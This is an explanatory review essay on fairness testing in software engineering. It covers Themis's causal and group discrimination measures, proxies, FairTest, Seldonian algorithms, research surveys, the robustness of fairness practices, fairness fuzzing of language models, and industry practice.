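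The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which LOAN lent by income alone and had a causal score of zero but a group score of 0.6. The 0.6 came from 200 actual applicants, and more of the purple ones had high incomes. Among all possible applications, both races have the same distribution of incomes, so LOAN approves both at the same rate and its group score is also zero. The two definitions conflict only when someone measures approval rates in a population where race and income are correlated.

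This limits what a bank can learn from Themis's standard group score. A bank that wants equal approval rates among its own customers needs to measure apparent discrimination by supplying a set of realistic applications or an estimate of how often each kind occurs. Themis has a mode for this, but Galhotra and colleagues didn't evaluate it. This mode reports no confidence level, because the result can't be more accurate than the bank's description of its customers.

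Taken literally, the definition of apparent causal discrimination counts an application only if its altered copy also belongs to the population. A bank seldom has two customers who match in everything except race, so even a very biased program could score near zero. The definition would make more sense if it started with an actual customer and allowed the altered copy to be any possible application.

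### Proxies

The 2021 slides include a one-line program that approves a loan if the applicant's hair is longer than a threshold. Changing the applicant's gender does not affect the decision, although hair length is an obvious proxy for gender. The slides describe Themis as "sound but incomplete", meaning the discrimination it finds is real but it can miss some. A search over all the attributes would show that the program depends on hair length, but a person would still have to recognise why that matters. The same search would also flag income in an ordinary loan program.

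Amazon's same-day delivery software, for example, often excluded a minority neighbourhood while covering every one around it. Amazon said it considered distance to a warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime subscribers, and whether its carriers could deliver until 9 pm. After politicians and residents objected, the company agreed within days to serve the excluded areas of Boston, New York and Chicago.

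Galhotra and colleagues write that Themis could have detected the problem before release. It could have done so only if someone had first added each neighbourhood's racial makeup to realistic delivery data, because the software had no race input for Themis to change. In his 2023 lecture, Brun used Amazon as an example of fair software that "may appear to discriminate". This treats causal fairness as the real standard and unequal service as an appearance, although residents did go without deliveries and the 2018 paper leaves the choice of definition open.

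An earlier tool, FairTest (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), was better suited to such cases. It starts with records of real users and the outputs they received, then repeatedly divides the users into smaller groups, looking for those in which the output is most strongly associated with a protected attribute. The developer can also specify legitimate explanations for a difference. Galhotra and colleagues say that FairTest uses "manually written tests", in contrast to the automatic tests in Themis, but this describes it poorly, since the developer supplies data and the tool finds the affected groups.

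Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the office retailer Staples, which often offered discounts to online customers within about 20 miles of a competitor's shop. Low-income customers tended to live farther away and so paid more. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an experiment with made-up customers would miss this unless the profiles reproduced the link between income and location. Themis's standard tests don't reproduce such links. However, an association in FairTest's data can't establish that a program responds to race itself, which Themis can show with a single pair of inputs that differ only in race.

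Tramèr and colleagues also called these biases "new kinds of bugs" that programmers should fix as rigorously as security bugs. They wrote this three years before Brun and Meliou called discrimination a new kind of defect.

### Inputs that don't resemble people

Themis draws each value at random with equal probability, so rare characteristics turn up as often as common ones. The 11.27% that Galhotra and colleagues report is a share of these generated inputs, though they describe it as a share of "individuals". The figure for people in the census could be higher or lower.

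Some of those inputs are very unlikely. The census data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only the gender can produce a female husband. The dataset contains almost no such records, so the program's output may be poor evidence of how it treats real women. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, using education and age as an example. They mention another tool, FairML, that changes correlated inputs together, which makes the tests more realistic but can hide some discrimination.

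Themis also handles only categories, so a tester has to divide incomes into bands and choose a figure to represent each. Suppose LOAN requires an income of $60,000 from green applicants and $55,000 from purple ones. If the tester uses $75,000 to represent everyone between $50,000 and $100,000, Themis will find no discrimination.

### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to the idea that sex is a separate trait whose effects a researcher can isolate. They compare sex to Catholicism. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, not causes or merely effects of it. If all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

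Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, as it arose because women applied more often to competitive ones. A common causal analysis treats department choice as an effect of sex and measures the effect that remains when that choice is held constant. They argue that the association of some subjects with men is part of what sex means socially, so removing it changes what is being studied. That association is also part of why sex discrimination is especially wrong. Rejecting people with attached earlobes would be arbitrary, but earlobes don't affect people's place in society as sex does.

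Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly criticize causal models of society, and Themis doesn't use one. It changes a field in a file and runs the program again. Datta, Sen and Zick had already measured the influence of a program's inputs in a similar way in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. To find out whether a hiring program uses gender or the ability to lift heavy weights, they keep the recorded lifting ability fixed, vary the recorded gender, and see whether the decision changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who skips Mass, and observe the decision. So their argument doesn't rule out using Themis to measure whether a program responds to its gender field.

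Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument casts doubt on whether a causal score of zero shows that a program doesn't discriminate by sex. If department choice or household role is part of what sex means, a program that penalises it may be acting on sex without reading the gender field. They don't say that every such program is wrongful, which would also take a moral argument. Themis lets a tester change several fields together, so a test for sex discrimination could change gender, marital status and household role at once. But the tester has to decide which fields to include, and a test for racial discrimination might have to include the applicant's neighbourhood.

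## How far has software engineering taken up the task?

Brun and Meliou began recruiting other researchers before their 2018 paper appeared. In May of that year, they and Brittany Johnson held FairWare 2018, a one-day workshop in Gothenburg. The three wrote in *Message from the FairWare 2018 Chairs* (2018) that its central goal was to stimulate research on the engineering side of fairness. Aws Albarghouthi spoke there about FairSquare. The National Science Foundation later gave Meliou and Brun a four-year grant of $1.05 million. According to UMass Amherst, they planned to define measures of fairness, develop algorithms for testing, verification and debugging, and tackle complex inputs such as faces and language.

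In 2021 the IEEE Computer Society's council on software engineering gave Brun an award for opening up fairness testing as a research direction. The award's co-chairs told UMass Amherst that the research community had taken up the technique enthusiastically. One of them, Tim Menzies, worked in the field himself and had co-written the 2019 poster by Chakraborty and colleagues. By March 2026 the organisers of a workshop at SANER (2026), a software engineering conference, were calling fairness "an essential non-functional requirement and quality attribute". Non-functional requirements, such as speed and security, concern how well a system does its job. Brun and Meliou had wanted fairness to have this status.

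### What Brun and colleagues built

*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2018) proposed a debugging method that finds the cause of a failure by changing the failing input slightly until the program works. In the paper's example, a Java library rejects the number "0Xfade" but accepts "0xfade". A tool called Holmes finds the working input automatically and shows the developer where the program's steps diverge, in this case at a check that omits the capital X. In an experiment with 37 developers, participants identified the cause 86% of the time with Holmes and 80% with standard tools. The method applied to 71% of the real Java defects in a benchmark, and it could help developers find the cause of 77% of those, or about 55% of the total.

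None of this measured fairness debugging, because the defects were ordinary ones. The idea should carry over in part, since Themis already produces pairs of nearly identical inputs that get different answers. But comparing the program's steps helps most when the fault is in a line a person wrote, and a neural network performs much the same arithmetic for every applicant. The tool also needs a way to measure how similar inputs are. Johnson and colleagues suggest that in software for apartment rentals, a different address may matter much less than a different salary. But in a discrimination case, the address may be the proxy that fully explains the different answers.

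Fairkit-learn meets the request for tools that show trade-offs. It trains many models with different methods and settings, then shows only those that no other model beats on both fairness and accuracy (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2023, *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?*). On records of criminal defendants, it narrowed about 80 models to seven. Accepting 63% accuracy instead of 68% raised the fairness score from 45% to 69%.

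In a study of 54 students, participants produced fairer models with fairkit-learn than with scikit-learn, a standard toolkit that has no fairness measures. Some participants still failed to choose the fairest models even when they had the information to do so. Johnson and colleagues concede that IBM's AI Fairness 360 may be better for engineers who care only about fairness. Fairkit-learn offers more than 70 measures of fairness and quality, and a bank would have to decide which of them mattered.

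Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas, Brun and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2019, build a fairness check into training. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and a permitted failure probability δ. If a(D) is the model the algorithm learns from data D, the algorithm must ensure that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. It trains a candidate model on some of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on g. If the bound is above zero, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Suppose a bank allows LOAN's approval rate for purple applicants to exceed the rate for green ones by at most five percentage points, and sets δ at 5%. A candidate model approves 50% of purple and 47% of green applicants in the held-out data. With 1,000 applicants of each race, the upper bound on the gap is about 6.7 points, so the algorithm returns no model.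 With 5,000 of each, the bound is about 4.6 points, so it returns the candidate. These bounds rely on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is approximate too. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a forerunner of the *Science* paper, versions with a strict guarantee tend to need too much data to be practical. The algorithm may also return nothing when a fair model exists, and its guarantee covers only applicants like those in the data.

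### What other researchers have studied

In *Software Fairness: An Analysis and Survey*, Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022) sorted 164 papers by purpose. Their counts for the stages of the agenda follow.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 4 |
| Design | 15 |
| Testing | 20 |
| Debugging | 8 |
| Verification, including certification and proofs | 18 |

Another 35 papers dealt with datasets and 14 with reducing bias. Even the low figure for requirements overstates the work on them. Of the three papers Soremekun and colleagues name as treating fairness as a requirement, one is Brun and Meliou's own call to action and another is Verma and Rubin's catalogue. They also call verification under-studied, although by their count it has nearly as many papers as testing. They use "verification" loosely, though, and describe Themis as a kind of verifier even though it only samples a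 program's behaviour.

Maintenance received the least attention. Soremekun and colleagues found one recent paper on how compressing a model affects its fairness, and no work to help engineers test for fairness regressions after such a change. They also found that software engineering researchers had barely studied fairness in systems that use text, images or sound.

Of the 164 papers, 152 appeared in 2017 or later, and Soremekun and colleagues link the increase to Themis, a software testing paper published that year. But only about a quarter of the papers came from venues in software engineering, programming languages and security, so Themis is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The journal version of the survey, published in February 2026, still covers 164 papers and finds requirements under-studied, as the preprint did. The preprint's search ended in early 2022, so newer work has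 to be considered separately.

### Writing a requirement that someone can check

In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) object that Brun and Meliou called for attention to fairness from the start without offering a technical way to provide it. They give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background", which no tester could check. They argue that a usable requirement would state whom it protects, which characteristics the program should not use, which other data it may use even if the results are unequal, and which definition of fairness applies. The statement about permitted data is especially useful because it would settle whether LOAN may equalise approval rates by favouring a district where only green applicants live, which the definitions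 of fairness alone leave open.

Ramadan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical bank with two programs. The first lawfully uses customers' nationality to produce a risk score for money laundering. The second uses that score to set credit limits, so it may discriminate by nationality even though it never receives that information. The example shows how two components can discriminate through their interaction. Running Themis on the second program alone would not detect discrimination by nationality, so an engineer would have to test both programs together.

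To help people write and check requirements, Ramadan and colleagues propose a knowledge graph, a structured map of laws, definitions, sensitive attributes and proxies. They had not yet built it. Qusai Ramadan had already presented a position paper at FairWare in 2018 on finding discrimination at the design stage. A tool called MBFair can now check some designs before anyone writes the code, but only for programs made of if-then rules and only for individual fairness, which Ramadan and colleagues define as making the same decision for any two people who differ only in protected characteristics.

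European law is a further difficulty. Ramadan and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires bias audits of high-risk systems, while EU data protection law restricts the collection of sensitive data. Themis avoids part of this problem by using made-up applicants. But a bank that wants to compare approval rates among its real customers still needs to know, or estimate, which group each customer belongs to.

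### Do recommended practices hold up?

Engineers can also follow published advice, such as leaving out certain inputs or adjusting a model's predictions after training. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight such practices on six datasets to see whether a practice that helps on one dataset also helps on a slightly different one.

To create the different versions, Monjezi and colleagues inferred from each dataset a graph of which attributes influence which. The direction of influence often can't be determined from the data. In American census records, for instance, gender might influence occupation, or occupation might shape how people perceive gender. They generated artificial datasets from both graphs, applied the same practice to each, and searched for pairs of datasets in which the practice affected fairness differently. They measured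 fairness as the gap between groups in how often the model correctly predicts a favourable outcome.

Two methods of adjusting a finished model did poorly. Setting a separate threshold for each group held up in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and learning method, and the other method held up in 2. In one case, separate thresholds narrowed the gap by 10 percentage points on one version of the census data and widened it by 27 on another.

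These figures give engineers a reason to repeat fairness tests after retraining, since a modest change in the data could undo a repair. They don't measure how often the methods fail in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures and the data were artificial. Monjezi and colleagues propose their method as a basis for regression tests that would detect an undone repair, which is the kind of work that Soremekun and colleagues could not find.

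The results also weaken the case for general advice about hyperparameters. Monjezi and colleagues found no settings for logistic regression that were fair or unfair across all the versions, although their introduction describes the settings as robust. Saeid Tizpaz-Niari co-wrote both this study and the 2022 study that looked for settings with a systematic effect. Tuning may still help with a particular dataset, as Chakraborty and colleagues found, but an engineer has to check the result each time.

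### Testing language models

Language models now give advice on hiring and credit, and their output is text instead of a yes or no. *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models*, by Vasconcelos and Canedo (August 2026), reported 8,880 tests of commercial models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. One set of tests, similar to those of Themis, used pairs of Portuguese prompts about subjects such as jobs and loans that differed only in a person's gender, ethnicity or age. The models failed on 79% of the 840 pairs.

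That number is much less alarming than it sounds. A pair failed if the two replies scored below 0.80 for similarity of meaning, or if their tone differed by more than a set amount. The test didn't check whether the model had changed its recommendation. Vasconcelos and Canedo adapted the 0.80 from an American employment guideline, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another group's. But a threshold for hiring rates is no basis for deciding how similar two long answers should be. The median similarity was 0.804, so nearly half the pairs failed on this criterion alone.

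Another set of tests changed details that should be irrelevant, such as a person's hobbies or pets. The models failed 70% of these, even with slightly looser thresholds, and in 478 of 1,080 pairs the decision itself changed. A loan applicant could reasonably object to a decision that depends on a pet. But the result also suggests that much of the 79% reflects general instability rather than a response to gender or ethnicity. Vasconcelos and Canedo acknowledge that language models can give different replies to the same prompt, but they did not measure how often two such replies would fail their test. A better experiment would repeat every prompt many times and test whether changing the person's gender alters the replies more than repetition does.

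### Who tests for fairness at work?

de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a South American software company in mid-2024. They worked on four AI projects, including a sign language translator and a face recognition system. The researchers began with software testers, but soon found that data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing. Testers mainly helped to define scenarios.

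Their methods were improvised. Some people altered images, changing a person's shirt or hands, or generated artificial examples of groups missing from the data. Others used accuracy, precision and recall to look for bias. These measures can reveal unequal treatment when calculated separately for each group, but an overall figure can hide it. One participant similarly warned that accuracy can be misleading when the data are unbalanced.

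The participants described five obstacles: poor or unrepresentative data, too little time, a lack of suitable tools and measures, teams without the relevant knowledge or diversity, and models whose behaviour they could not explain. Several also said they had not thoroughly tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data. Better test generators would help with only some of these problems. A team under pressure to release a product might not use even a free tool, and a tool cannot identify the groups that the team has overlooked.

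The interviews come from one company, so they can't show how common these habits are. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) reviewed a wider range of evidence in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, using 65 non-academic sources such as blog posts and industry reports. Of the passages on how to manage fairness, 55 were about training models and reducing their bias, 31 about monitoring, and 30 about data, but only 14 were about requirements and policy, and 9 about testing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that practice is mainly reactive, with teams addressing fairness during or after model development.

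Their counts measure what people write about, which may differ from what companies do. Some categories are also broad. One passage they counted as fairness monitoring is about keeping automatic system logs for a specified period and doesn't mention fairness. Still, the shortage of material on requirements matches what Soremekun and colleagues found in academic research.

### Can users detect a fairness defect?

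Chakraborty and colleagues argued that engineers must deal with unfair software because users will complain about it. This assumes users can tell when software is unfair, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision and usually can't know what LOAN would have decided had the applicant been purple. Someone who can rerun the program or inspect many decisions has a much better chance of finding out.

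Even people who have information about a model may miss its bias. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), by Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues including Brun, used experiments with more than 1,500 participants to examine how the design of charts and text affects people's trust in a model and their perception of its bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), by Brun and other colleagues, compared five visual tools for explaining a model's behaviour to non-experts. The better participants understood a biased model, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted it. When the researchers changed the visual design to improve understanding, trust fell, which indicates that the design was a cause of the drop.

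This is encouraging because a good explanation can help ordinary users notice a defect. However, the researchers could also raise trust by adjusting the design so that people perceived less bias, even when their understanding remained high. A company could win users' trust by changing the chart without changing the model, so trust is a poor test of whether engineers have fixed anything.

It may also depend on who the users are. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, another study that Brun co-wrote, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT, including men, women and non-binary or transgender people. Participants of different genders had similar views of its accuracy but differed in how much they trusted it. The sample is too small to show how large such differences are in general, but the study is a reason not to rely on one group of users to report problems.

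### Has deployed software become fairer?

None of this research compares a system in public use before and after its engineers adopted fairness methods. Monjezi and colleagues still used census income data in 2026, as Galhotra and colleagues had in 2017. Vasconcelos and Canedo tested commercial products, but only at one point in time. Amazon changed its same-day delivery after public objections, not after a failed fairness test.

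Existing theory is enough to gather better evidence. A bank could publish its approval rates and causal scores before and after a change, along with any change in its mix of applicants. Researchers could give each new version of a language model the same prompts. Vasconcelos and Canedo saved the replies they collected, so others could grade them again by a better standard and compare them with replies from later models.
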